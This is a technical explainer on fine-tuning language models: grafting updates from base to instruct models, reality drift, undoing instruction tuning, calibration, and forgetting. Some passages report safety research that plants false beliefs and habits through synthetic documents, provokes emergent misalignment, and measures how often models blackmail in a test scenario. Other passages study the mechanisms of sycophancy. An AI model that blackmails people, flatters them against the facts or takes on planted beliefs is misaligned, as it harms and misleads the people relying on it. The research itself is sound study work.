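GIFT's lead over Shadow-FT is easier to trust, since both methods train the base model on the same data with the same settings. A further test on Qwen2.5-7B helps explain the lead. Weighting tokens by the base model's own probabilities raised the average from 38.0 to 41.0, and using the instruct model's probabilities raised it to 42.9. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving less weight to improbable tokens, regardless of which model supplied the probabilities. The test didn't include an instruct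 model fine-tuned directly with the same weighting, which would have shown how much of GIFT's success depends on training the update on the base model and then adding it to the instruct model.

The weighting may also work poorly for facts that are new to the instruct model. If a support reply contains the name of a product launched last month, the instruct model assigns that name a very low probability, so GIFT gives it little weight. Medical exam questions are a weak test of this problem because the instruct model already answered most of them correctly. A company with many new names and prices in its data should also try grafting without the weighting.

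### Training on documents

*Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) tested grafting with plain documents, which matters to anyone who has only manuals and reports to train on. For the training data, a language model wrote thousands of synthetic news articles, evaluation reports and company memos about a world slightly different from ours. AI safety researchers train on such documents to give a model false beliefs or bad habits that they can then study.

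In this case the documents described PRISM-4, a fictional AI system from a fictional company called Nexus Research. Each of four collections described it as having a different habit, such as promoting itself or bringing up animal welfare. The animal-welfare collection had about 40,000 documents and 13.6 million tokens, a size an ordinary company could manage.

#### Reality drift and preference coherence

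Training on these documents should make a model treat Nexus Research as real without making it treat Harry Potter as real. To check this, the researchers gave models unfinished answers such as "Is Harry Potter real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. They repeated this with several wordings for 50 real people, places and things, 49 from well-known fiction, and 47 whose names they had made up, such as Orrenhaus Labs.

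Separation is the average probability of "real" for the real entities minus the average for one of the other groups. Reality drift is the amount of separation that a model loses in training:

reality drift = separation before training − separation after training

Before training, Qwen3-14B assigned "real" an average probability of 92.9% for real entities and 5.5% for made-up ones, a separation of 87.4 points. Direct training on the documents reduced the separation to 31.4 points, a drift of 56.0. Grafting reduced it to 69.7, a drift of 17.7, so it avoided about two thirds of the damage. The model's probability that Harry Potter is real rose from 1% to 55% after direct training and to 25% after grafting.

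These percentages compare only two words, which together often had less than 5% of the model's total probability. Nutter and colleagues therefore also let the models write out their replies and had another model classify them. Among replies that took a clear position, the directly trained Qwen3-14B treated made-up entities as real 58% of the time and the grafted model 10.5% of the time, so the difference isn't an artifact of the scoring method.

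The second kind of damage is a loss of preference coherence, meaning that a model chooses less decisively and consistently between options. The researchers had models choose between pairs from a list of 500 items and fitted a score for each item to the choices. For each pair, these scores give a probability P that the model prefers the first item, and coherence is the average of |2P − 1| across pairs. A model that chooses at random has a P of 0.5 and a coherence of 0, while one with a P of 0.9 for every pair has a coherence of 0.8. Fine-tuning may reasonably change which items a model prefers, but a coherence near zero means that it hardly has any preferences.

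The results below are averages over the four habits, with every measure multiplied by 100:

| Measure | Qwen3-14B, untouched | Direct | Grafted | Llama-3.3-70B, untouched | Direct | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in PRISM-4 and Nexus Research | 25.1 | 95.1 | 98.1 | 38.5 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| Separation of real from made-up | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
| Separation of real from fictional | 84.8 | 38.6 | 63.0 | 86.5 | 50.3 | 81.2 |
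| Preference coherence | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| General ability and tool use | 80.7 | 75.1 | 77.6 | 78.6 | 72.7 | 72.8 |
| Strength of the trained habit | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 | 27.2 | 74.6 | 42.5 |

On Llama-3.3-70B, grafting did not protect general ability, which fell by about six points with both methods. Grafting also increased the habit only about a third as much as direct training did, even though the grafted model was just as likely to treat PRISM-4 as real. Grafting seems to transfer facts more reliably than behaviour, at least when the training data is documents. It would therefore suit a company adding product knowledge better than one trying to change how its assistant talks.

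#### Matching the strength of the training

A method that changes a model less will do less damage, so part of grafting's advantage could come from its weaker effect. The researchers addressed this with five false claims, including one that Ed Sheeran had won the Olympic 100 metres. Grafted Qwen3-14B gave answers consistent with the false claims 82% of the time, compared with 93% after direct training. For a closer match, they then used earlier checkpoints from direct training, which gave such answers 84% of the time.

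Grafting still did much less damage. General ability was 78.9 before training, 78.1 after grafting and 66.3 at the matching point in direct training. Preference coherence fell from 65.3 to 60.1 with grafting and to 33.1 with direct training. So for facts, grafting's advantage isn't only because the model learns less. The researchers didn't make this comparison for the habits on Llama-3.3-70B, where grafting's effect was weakest.

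#### A much larger model

The gap was smaller on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token. Its score for separating real from made-up entities was 83.8 before training, 77.0 after direct training and 79.5 after grafting. Preference coherence was 67.7, 56.8 and 63.4, in the same order. General ability was almost the same after both methods, and the habit was slightly stronger after grafting.

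Direct training did less harm here, which left less for grafting to prevent. It also had less effect, with belief in the imaginary company and its AI reaching only about 75, compared with at least 95 on the smaller models. Nutter's team thinks this is because they hadn't tuned the settings for such a large model. They trained one habit with one random seed, which is enough to show that grafting can work at this size but not to estimate how much it helps.

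### Comparison with genuine mid-training

Grafting approximates a more expensive procedure, in which a developer trains the base model on the documents and then repeats the post-training. To see how good the approximation is, Nutter's group carried out the whole procedure on Qwen3-14B. They trained the base model on the animal-welfare documents mixed with ordinary educational web pages, then on 200,000 instruction examples. A control model had the same training with more web pages in place of the documents. For direct training, they trained the finished control model on the documents. For the graft, they added to the control model the difference between the two base models. Two random seeds gave these averages:

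| Measure | Control | Genuine mid-training | Direct training | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the trained habit | 28.6 | 45.9 | 65.8 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.8 | 91.8 | 2.5 | 64.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.9 | 73.7 | 54.3 | 63.7 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 5.0 | 7.4 | 47.0 | 31.8 |
| Preference coherence | 17.6 | 16.3 | 10.8 | 14.3 |

The graft came closer than direct training to the result of genuine mid-training on everything except the habit, which it exaggerated even more than direct training did. Genuine mid-training caused almost no reality drift, while the graft avoided only 34% of the drift that direct training caused. Grafting is therefore a better substitute for genuine mid-training than direct training is, but a developer who can repeat the post-training would get a less damaged model.

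The collapse in mathematics after direct training depended heavily on the learning rate. At a fifth of the original rate, the directly trained model solved 87% of the problems and still had a stronger habit (56.7) than the genuine mid-trained model. This result comes from a single run on 200 problems. The researchers compared learning rates only on mathematics and the habit, so a lower rate may not have prevented reality drift. Still, lowering the learning rate is much easier than grafting, so it is worth trying first.

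A graft also gave a misleading result in a test on 120-billion-parameter Nemotron models, which Cho and colleagues had trained on documents about how an AI should behave. In a scenario that tempts a model to blackmail someone, the control model did so in 37% of runs after supervised fine-tuning, the genuine mid-trained model in 31.5% and the grafted model in 1.2%. Post-training seems to have removed most of what the documents taught, whereas the graft was added after post-training. The graft may suit someone who only wants the better behaviour, but it would have given a far too optimistic prediction of the result of genuine mid-training.

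### Where to train the update and how strongly to apply it

An early post-training checkpoint can't replace the base model for training the update. Nutter's group trained separate updates on the OLMo-3-32B base model, two intermediate post-training checkpoints and the final instruct model, then added each to the final model. The final model scored 72.1 at separating real from made-up entities before any update. Its score fell to 69.5 with the base model's update and to between 41.8 and 48.7 with the others. An update trained on the SFT checkpoint did about as much damage as one trained on the final model, so the first training on instructions seems to be the step that makes later updates harmful.

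The same update also worked on every later checkpoint in the series. If a developer releases a new instruct version of the same base model, a company could add its existing update without training again, though it would still have to test the result. An entirely new base model would need a new update.

A developer can also multiply the update by some factor before adding it. When Wu's team tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, the exact factor mattered little: the mathematics average was 56.2 without the update, 59.0 at half strength, 59.5 at full strength and 57.9 at double strength. It mattered much more when Nutter's group used harmful conversations to provoke emergent misalignment (bad behaviour well beyond the training task). The grafted update had almost no such effect until they multiplied it by 2.5 or 3. In the false-claims experiment, however, raising the strength quickly broke the model.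 A sensible approach is to start at full strength, then test a few other values on held-out requests.

### When there is no base model

Wu and colleagues point out that grafting isn't an option for a model released without its base version, such as Qwen3-Next. For document training, a simpler precaution needs only the instruct model. The developer puts the same marker at the start of every training document and leaves it out of the loss, so the model learns to associate the documents with the marker but not to write it. With Qwen3-14B, this reduced the directly trained model's average belief in made-up entities from 58.8% to 27.7%, close to the 23.2% for grafting without markers. It also weakened the trained habit by about 13 points, which is the main drawback of grafting too.

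## What remains of instruction tuning after attempts to remove it

Some people have only an instruct model but want a base model, perhaps for more varied prose or better-calibrated probabilities. If the developer released the base weights, they can download them. Otherwise they have to try to undo the post-training. Attempts so far have produced models that write much like base models on ordinary text but sometimes still act as assistants when the prompt looks like a chat. It is hard to say how much instruction tuning remains in general, because most studies compare base and instruct models, and few measure a model after someone has tried to remove its instruction tuning.

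### Subtracting the instruction difference

Anyone who has both the base and instruct weights can remove instruction tuning completely, since subtracting the difference between them from the instruct model gives θ_inst − (θ_inst − θ_base) = θ_base, the original base model. Traces of instruction tuning only matter when the base model is unreleased or when someone has trained the instruct model further.

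In the two-weight example used for grafting, the base model's weights were (2.0, −1.0) and the instruction difference was (0.1, 0.2). If a company fine-tunes the instruct model and gets (2.3, −0.7), subtracting the difference gives (2.2, −0.9), which is the base model plus the company's own update of (0.2, 0.1). If the company trained on chat replies, that update probably also contains some assistant habits, and subtracting the instruction difference won't remove them.

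### Partial adaptation

A developer with both models can also turn instruction tuning down without removing it, by adding only a fraction λ of the instruction difference to the base weights. This is called partial adaptation and needs no training. In *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried it on 18 open models, raising λ from 0 to 1 in steps of one eighth. They scored each mixture on 21 datasets of classic language tasks, such as classifying texts and finding answers in a passage, with a few worked examples in the prompt. They also used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4o judges how often a model's answers to open-ended requests beat those of an older GPT-4.

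The best score on the few-shot tasks always came at a λ below 1:

| Model | Base | Instruct | Best mixture | λ of best mixture | Change in AlpacaEval win rate, compared with instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | −15.8 points |
| Llama-2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 0.25 | −16.6 points |
| Llama-3 70B | 68.5 | 66.6 | 70.4 | 0.375 | −6.0 points |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 | −0.9 points |
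| Mixtral 8x22B | 67.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 0 | not measured |

For Llama-3 8B, the halfway mixture scored 2.5 points above the base model and 3.6 above the instruct model. But its win rate on open-ended requests fell by 15.8 points, so it would work well for sorting documents but poorly as a chatbot.

The best λ was below 1 for all 18 models, but this could have happened by chance. If all nine settings were equally good, there would be about a 12% probability that λ = 1 was never the best, since (8/9)¹⁸ ≈ 0.12. The size of the gains is more convincing. In 15 of the 18 models, the best mixture beat both the base and the instruct model by more than half a point. However, İrsoy and colleagues chose the best λ on the same tasks they report, which slightly inflates the mixtures' scores.

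Larger models often lost less from a small reduction in instruction tuning. At λ = 0.625, Llama-3 70B scored 4.9% higher than the instruct version on the few-shot tasks, while its win rate fell by no more than 1% in relative terms. It is unclear why mixing helps. Instruct models tend to be wordy, which makes short answers harder to extract, but this can't affect the many tasks that only compared the probabilities of fixed answers.

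### Why ablation doesn't restore a base model

Someone without the base weights could try to find the part of the network responsible for the assistant's behaviour and ablate (remove or suppress) it. This can weaken a particular behaviour, but it doesn't recover the base model, partly because instruction tuning changes so much of the network.

Instruction tuning also changes different parts of the model in different model families. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) examines the output layer, which turns a model's internal activity into a score for each token. In Gemma-2-2B, this layer was practically the same in the base and instruct versions, so the instruct version's ability to follow instructions must come from changes elsewhere. In a Qwen model, post-training reorganised parts of the layer, and some directions linked to brackets and punctuation in the base model were linked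 to Turkish, Korean and English words in the instruct model.

Instruct models also process some ordinary input differently from base models. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, had 15 models sort words into living and nonliving things and repeated each target word four times among other words. In all seven base models, repetition made the correct answer much more likely, no matter how many words came in between. The smallest gain in log-probability margin was 5.04, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 150 if the logarithm is natural. In most instruct models, the benefit was smaller and shrank as more words came between repetitions. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct, repetition made the correct answer less likely.

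Ren and Wang then ablated attention heads that attend to earlier occurrences of a word. This sharply reduced the effect of repetition in base models but not in instruct models. A component's role in one version of a model is therefore an unreliable guide to its role in the other.

Ablation usually sets a component's contribution to zero or to an average, and the base model's value may be neither. If a component contributes 0.4 to some behaviour in the base model and 1.0 in the instruct model, setting it to zero removes both the 0.6 that post-training added and the 0.4 that came from pretraining. Restoring the contribution to 0.4 requires knowing the base model's value, which is unavailable when the base model is unreleased.

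#### How other components compensate

When researchers ablate an important component, other components often seem to make up for part of the loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these components were already at work before the ablation. They studied how models judge whether a statement is true or false. In each of four instruct models, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Many later components, which they call counterweights, opposed those neurons in the intact model.

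They found that a later component's contribution roughly follows a straight line:

E(d) = own + γd

Here d is the strength of the main neurons' signal (1 when intact, 0 when removed, −1 when reversed), "own" is what the later component contributes without that signal, and γ is a fixed slope. A later component is a counterweight if its γ is negative. As an invented example, suppose the main neurons add 10 to the model's preference for the right answer, and a counterweight has an own value of 1 and a γ of −3. In the intact model the counterweight contributes 1 − 3 = −2, for a total of 8. With the main signal removed it contributes 1, so the total falls by 7, from 8 to 1, and measuring only the total underestimates the main neurons' contribution of 10. Of 81 later components that the neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights.

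The base versions of the same models compensated too, through the same components. For three of the four, Ahmad and colleagues give the share of the lost verdict that the components restored:

| Model | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22–27% | 9–10% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11–13% | 6–9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 24–25% | 8–11% |

Compensation therefore comes from pretraining rather than post-training. The instruct models restored a smaller share mainly because their full verdict was stronger to begin with. It was about three times as strong in Qwen's instruct version as in its base version, and about seven times as strong in Mistral's. In absolute terms, these two instruct models usually compensated more than their base versions.

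The study tested one task with a one-word answer, using plain prompts without a chat template, so the same percentages may not apply to an assistant's politeness or its habit of making lists. But it shows that the effect of ablating a component isn't a reliable measure of what the component did, which makes it harder to find the parts that would have to change.

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that a behaviour suppressed by ablation can partly return during later, ordinary fine-tuning, even though the edit that suppressed it stays almost intact.

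### Training on plain text

A more direct approach is to train the instruct model on ordinary documents, as in pretraining, until it continues text again instead of answering it. VentureBeat (2025) reported that when the researcher Jack Morris did this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the model wrote like a base model again but sometimes still acted as a polite chatbot in a dialogue format.

Traces of instruction tuning can survive further training on web pages for the same reason that modern knowledge survives fine-tuning on old books. Ordinary web pages don't contain the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so training on them changes what the model writes after that marker only as a side effect. Many different sets of weights can also give nearly the same probabilities on web pages, so a model can match the base model on those pages and still differ from it in a chat.

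Those side effects can be large. *IKnow* (2025) tries to prevent continued pretraining from weakening a model's ability to follow instructions by putting the training text into an instruction-and-response format. The weakening is useful to someone who wants a base model, but it is an uneven way to remove instruction tuning, since the training text will happen to disturb some behaviours more than others.

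#### Whether models spring back

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) argues that post-training is easy to reverse. Its experiments compare training a model forward to a later stage of alignment with training it back toward an earlier one. Training back gave a lower training loss for every model and dataset tested. The paper calls this elasticity and says a post-trained model returns quickly to its pretraining distribution when new training pushes it in that direction.

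Further training can restore a model's old behaviour without undoing all the effects of fine-tuning. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests this on Gemma-2-2B by training it for up to 1,024 steps in one direction and then in the opposite direction until its behaviour score returns to the starting level. The probability that the model gave to the original training examples still depended on the length of the first training run, which should not matter if the reversal were complete. Models that had gone through a longer first run also relearned the behaviour faster.

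The two results are compatible because further training can quickly move a model's behaviour back towards that of the base model and still leave traces of instruction tuning that an ordinary behaviour test misses. If someone tries to recover a base model this way, later fine-tuning on a few chat examples could bring back much more of the old assistant's behaviour than those examples contain.

### Where traces are likely to show

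#### Style and variety

An instruct model gives a narrower range of answers than a base model, and this is among the best-measured differences between them. In the Olmo 3 experiments, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that the final reasoning model kept 38% of the base model's diversity and the final direct-answer model kept 34%. On average, sixteen answers from the base model amounted to about 3.4 clearly different ones, compared with about 1.8 for either final model. On creative writing the number fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although a judge model chose the post-trained stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time.

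Checking only the wording could miss this loss. On the same creative-writing task, the reasoning model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so it was telling much the same story in different words. Someone checking a supposedly restored base model should therefore compare what its stories are about as well as counting different words.

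Changing the prompt doesn't bring the variety back. When the Olmo 3 researchers made the reasoning model answer without reasoning first, it became much less accurate on hard problems, but its answers were no more varied on nearly all tasks. On stories, the score for varied meaning rose slightly, by 0.046. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reaches a similar result with stories beginning "Once upon a time", using a language model to label each story's main character, setting, genre and five other features. The instruct models' stories were much less varied than the base models' under every prompting method tried, including asking for several stories at once, and larger instruct models generally produced less variety than small ones. The loss of variety must therefore be largely in the weights.

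#### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Expected calibration error measures this by grouping answers by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence, and 50 are right, the error is 0.40.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found far higher calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) in instruct models than in base models on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For Gemma-3-12B, the error rose from 0.02 to 0.53, while accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. If the instruct version was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence must have been about 93%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the error rose from 0.06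 to 0.45.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a smaller increase. Across six pairs of models, instruction tuning raised the error by an average of 13.1 percentage points (0.131 on the scale above), and using the chat template added another 2.7 points. Dropping the template would therefore undo only about a sixth of the total increase, and the rest comes from the weights.

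Mixing the base and instruct weights recovers much more. Hu and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B, with a weight of 0.7 on the instruct version, and tested the result on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The mixture's calibration error was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the instruct model, and its accuracy was 33.0%, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the instruct model. Mixing also made Gemma-3-12B's answers more varied. But the method requires the base weights, and toxic output increased as the base model's share grew, so a developer would have to test the mixture's safety separately.

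#### Self-description and small word choices

Evidence about how these models describe themselves is mostly anecdotal. For example, gpt-oss sometimes went back to responding like a polite chatbot. A model that calls itself an AI assistant after plain-text training may do so because of its earlier post-training, or because such statements are common in recent web text.

Post-training can also leave traces in choices that seem unrelated to it. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, looked for prompts where a base model gave two ordinary words nearly equal probability. They recorded the one word that a post-trained descendant of that base (the teacher) chose for each prompt, then trained another descendant (the student) on those choices. The student improved in areas unrelated to the prompts, such as scientific knowledge and reading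 comprehension. The signal was stronger when post-training had changed the teacher more.

The teacher models had not been through any attempt at removal, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this signal would survive one. It does suggest testing where the base model rates two words as nearly equally likely, because even a small leftover change in the weights can change which one ranks higher. A test with obvious answers would not reveal such a change.

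### Traits that the base model already had

Some of what people associate with instruct models doesn't come from instruction tuning. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied why a model that knows the right answer to a multiple-choice question switches to a wrong answer after the user endorses that wrong answer. They ran each question with and without the user's opinion, then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run without the opinion into the run with it. If this moved the model back toward the right answer, that head had helped cause the switch.

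When the experiment was repeated on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same as in the instruct version. Their average effect was also almost identical, at 0.117 in the base model and 0.118 in the instruct model, on a scale where 1 means that copying a head fully restores the original preference. This is not strong evidence that sycophancy comes from pretraining, because the late heads retrieve answers in general, even when no one states an opinion.

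Of the ten strongest early heads, which carry the user's opinion, seven were the same in the base and instruct models, so the base model already had much of the mechanism. But post-training more than doubled the average effect of the instruct model's ten strongest heads, from 0.051 in the base model to 0.116. Ablating these heads completely would therefore remove the effect they had in the base model as well as what post-training added.

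"I believe the answer is (B)" assumes a conversation between two parties, so Chen and colleagues gave both versions of the model the bare statement "The answer is (B)" instead. A base model that continues the text with B may be keeping the document consistent, which isn't quite the same as deferring to a user. They used only questions where the statement had changed the answer in both versions, so the comparison shows how the models were misled but not how often.

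A second experiment shows how reward training can strengthen an existing computation. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026), models had to predict the next letter produced by a process with hidden states. To do this well, a model has to estimate the process's current hidden state. In three pairs of Qwen models, a simple probe could read this estimate from the activations about equally well before and after post-training. When the researchers rewarded two base models only for predicting the right class of letter, the models' preferences between classes became 10 to 20 times as strong, measured in log-odds. Keeping the models' predictions close to those of the base model during training prevented this.

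An instruct model can also inherit unwanted traits from its base model. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* finds clusters of problematic vocabulary in the output layers of base models, and these clusters were still there after post-training. Retraining an instruct model to behave like its base would not remove them, because the base has them too.

Modern pretraining text makes a model more likely to inherit an assistant's style. It includes chatbot conversations posted online, and developers often add synthetic text and instruction data, as the Allen Institute did in Olmo 3's midtraining. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* reports that OpenAI's davinci-002 was the last model it compared whose training data had no synthetic text from earlier language models, and that it came close to human writing on one dimension of style where most of the other models failed. A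 recent base model can therefore sound somewhat like an assistant without any post-training. Stock assistant phrases in the chat version of a historical model such as talkie almost certainly come from post-training.

### Testing the matching base model

The way to separate inherited traits from residue is to give the same test to the base model, the instruct model and the model after the attempt at removal. The share of the instruction-tuning effect that remains is

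remaining share = (treated − base) / (instruct − base)

where each term is how often that model shows the trait. Some invented results for 200 prompts:

| Trait | Base | Instruct | After attempted removal | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens by offering help | 2% | 82% | 18% | 20% |
| Uses a bulleted list | 30% | 70% | 40% | 25% |
| Accepts a wrong opinion | 35% | 40% | 36% | 20%, but too uncertain to use |

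Lists still appear in 40% of answers, but the base model would have produced three quarters of them anyway. Without that comparison, lists would look like the most persistent trace of instruction tuning. The figure for accepting wrong opinions means little, because the base and instruct models differ by only 5 points and chance could easily move each result by 3 or 4. A negative share would mean that the attempt had gone past the base model, as a complete ablation might.

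All three models should receive identical text, both as a plain document and in the chat format, because a trace of instruction tuning may appear in only one of them. Testing on web text alone would make almost any removal attempt look successful, because the differences that Wolfram and Schein found in Gemma-2-9B appeared mainly on instructions. The models should also all answer immediately or all reason first. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that base models are well calibrated when they answer immediately but underconfident on mathematics when they reason first. Comparing a base model's immediate answers with answers a treated model gives after reasoning would therefore show a difference in calibration even if no instruction tuning remained.

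When a model's base version is unreleased, the developer can apply the same removal method to the instruct version of a similar model whose base is available, then compare the result with that base. This shows how well the method works in a known case, but the share of instruction tuning that remains could be quite different in a model with heavier post-training. A base model of another size from the same family can also give a rough idea of which traits come from pretraining, if both models were pretrained on similar text.

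## Recognising overfitting and forgetting

Fine-tuning can damage a model through overfitting, forgetting or format specialisation, though people often call all three overfitting. In format specialisation, the model answers other requests in the training task's format, even when it retains the knowledge needed to answer correctly. Each failure needs its own test, because forgetting and format specialisation can occur while the model's score on the training task is still rising.

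| Failure | What to measure | On what data | How it looks during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Loss and accuracy | New examples of the training task | Training loss keeps falling, but held-out loss levels off and then rises |
| Forgetting | Accuracy compared with the model before training | Tasks that the training data doesn't cover | Scores fall, sometimes while held-out loss is still improving |
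| Format specialisation | Share of answers in the training format | Tasks that call for another format | The share jumps early, sometimes within a few hundred steps |

### When held-out loss turns upward

In DatologyAI's experiments, held-out domain loss began to rise after about five epochs of fine-tuning, but only after many more in specialised pretraining. The researchers described the loss during specialised pretraining as the sum of a falling curve and a rising one:

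test loss = A·T^(−p) + C + G·T^q

T is the number of pretraining tokens so far, and the other letters are positive constants fitted to the results. The first two terms give the training loss on the domain text, which falls towards C. The last term is the gap between training and test loss, which grows as the model repeats the text. A larger share of domain text raises both p and q, so the training loss falls faster and the gap grows faster.

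The test loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

−pA·T^(−p−1) + qG·T^(q−1) = 0

Multiplying by T^(p+1) and rearranging gives the turning point:

T* = (pA / qG)^(1/(p+q))

As an invented example, suppose T is measured in billions of tokens, with A = 1.2, p = 0.25, C = 1, G = 0.004 and q = 0.75. Then p + q = 1, and T* = (0.25 × 1.2) / (0.75 × 0.004) = 100 billion tokens.

| Tokens | Training loss | Gap | Test loss |
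|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 1.45 | 0.08 | 1.53 |
| 100 billion | 1.38 | 0.13 | 1.51 |
| 200 billion | 1.32 | 0.21 | 1.53 |
| 400 billion | 1.27 | 0.36 | 1.63 |

Between 50 and 100 billion tokens, the gap between training and test loss grows by more than half, but the test loss still falls. A growing gap alone is therefore not a reason to stop training.

The researchers fitted the formula to runs with up to 5% domain text and used it to predict the whole curve for a 10% mixture. It predicted that overfitting would begin at around 70 billion tokens, or 23 passes through the 300-million-token dataset. They call this prediction correct, but they also say the real run was getting worse by about 50 billion tokens. The formula is good enough to rule out a bad mixture before doing a full run. It doesn't give a number of fine-tuning epochs, because the researchers needed a separate curve for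 the effect of fine-tuning.

### When loss and accuracy disagree

A rising held-out loss doesn't always mean worse answers. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 mathematics problems and compared the checkpoints after three and ten epochs. On GSM8K, the later checkpoint had 4.5 times the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) but solved 76.4% of the problems, compared with 75.6% for the earlier one. A mathematics problem usually has many valid solutions, and the loss depends only on the probability of the one in the dataset. A model can assign a very high probability to its own route to the answer and a low probability to the reference solution.

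The extra epochs lowered the average on six other sets of problems from 60.2 to 58.1. When the researchers added a harmless opening such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together" to the GSM8K prompts, the later checkpoint averaged 72.4% and the earlier one 74.1%.

The GPQA result is less convincing. Perplexity rose from 4.5 after two epochs to 40.5 after ten, while accuracy went from 22% to 25%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would also score 25%, and the model had no accuracy above chance to lose.

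The checkpoint a developer keeps can depend on whether they select by validation loss or validation accuracy. In one LoRA run, the checkpoint with the lowest loss came from epoch 2 and scored 51.7 on tests close to the training data and 70.6 on the others. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy came from epoch 9 and scored 53.0 and 67.9. With PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, the lowest-loss checkpoint again came from epoch 2, but it scored three points lower than the highest-accuracy checkpoint on the close tests and no higher on the others. Ruan and colleagues suggest taking the most accurate checkpoint whose validation loss stays within a set range.

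No single number of epochs is safe for every dataset. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that for long worked reasoning, many epochs on a small dataset beat fewer epochs on a larger one when the number of updates was the same. It suggests using accuracy on the training tokens to decide when to stop, but leaves open why so much repetition helps.

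### Forgetting while the domain score rises

Held-out examples of the training task can't reveal forgetting. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) showed this in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, using a card game in which the model must combine four cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. The researchers also tested the model with a changed rule, under which they counted as 11, 12 and 13. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision had learned the answer format by about checkpoint 50. Its accuracy under the changed rule rose until about checkpoint 140 and then fell, while on new games under the original rule its loss kept falling and its accuracy kept rising.

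Strictly speaking, the model lost part of a skill that it had gained earlier in the same training run. A second experiment is closer to what most people mean by forgetting. The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen-2.5 models on worked reasoning and compared the final checkpoint with an earlier one:

| Model and test | Earlier checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics average | 59.7 | 62.5 |
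| 7B, average of six other tests | 55.3 | 51.1 |
| 7B, instruction following | 61.4 | 52.1 |
| 3B, mathematics average | 48.5 | 51.0 |
| 3B, average of six other tests | 46.4 | 42.0 |
| 3B, instruction following | 54.2 | 47.3 |

Jin and colleagues chose the earlier checkpoint because it did best on the other tests, which makes the later drop look somewhat larger than it is. Some of the tests were also small. All the MMLU-Pro scores are multiples of 1/70, which suggests a sample of 70 questions, so the 7B model's fall from 67.1 to 65.7 would be a difference of one question. The drops in instruction following are harder to explain by chance, since the 7B model lost about 9 points and the 3B model nearly 7.

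#### Counting lost answers one by one

An average score can also hide forgetting, because newly correct answers cancel out lost ones. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts the questions that a model got right before training and wrong afterwards, and separately counts those that went from wrong to right.

Some of these changes come from lucky guesses. If a model either knows an answer or picks one of k options at random, the share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance is

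(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

Suppose a model scores 70% on 1,000 four-option questions both before and after training, but 80 answers have gone from right to wrong and another 80 from wrong to right. Chance alone would turn about 0.3 / 3 × 0.3 = 3% of the answers, or 30, from right to wrong. The other 50 or so were forgotten, even though the score didn't change. This correction is only rough, because real models don't guess evenly among the options. A developer can check it by running the model twice before training and counting how many answers change.

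Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting across almost 30 combinations of models and training methods. Instruct models trained on small sets of worked reasoning lost very little. Models trained on large amounts of code reasoning lost much more, but part of that loss was a problem with the format of their answers.

### Format specialisation

In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned an older model, Google's 13-billion-parameter mT5, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, answering only "True" or "False". They then gave it trivia questions, each with one worked example in the prompt. After 300 training steps, 90% of its answers were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it also gave one of those two answers to more than 99% of requests for a German translation.

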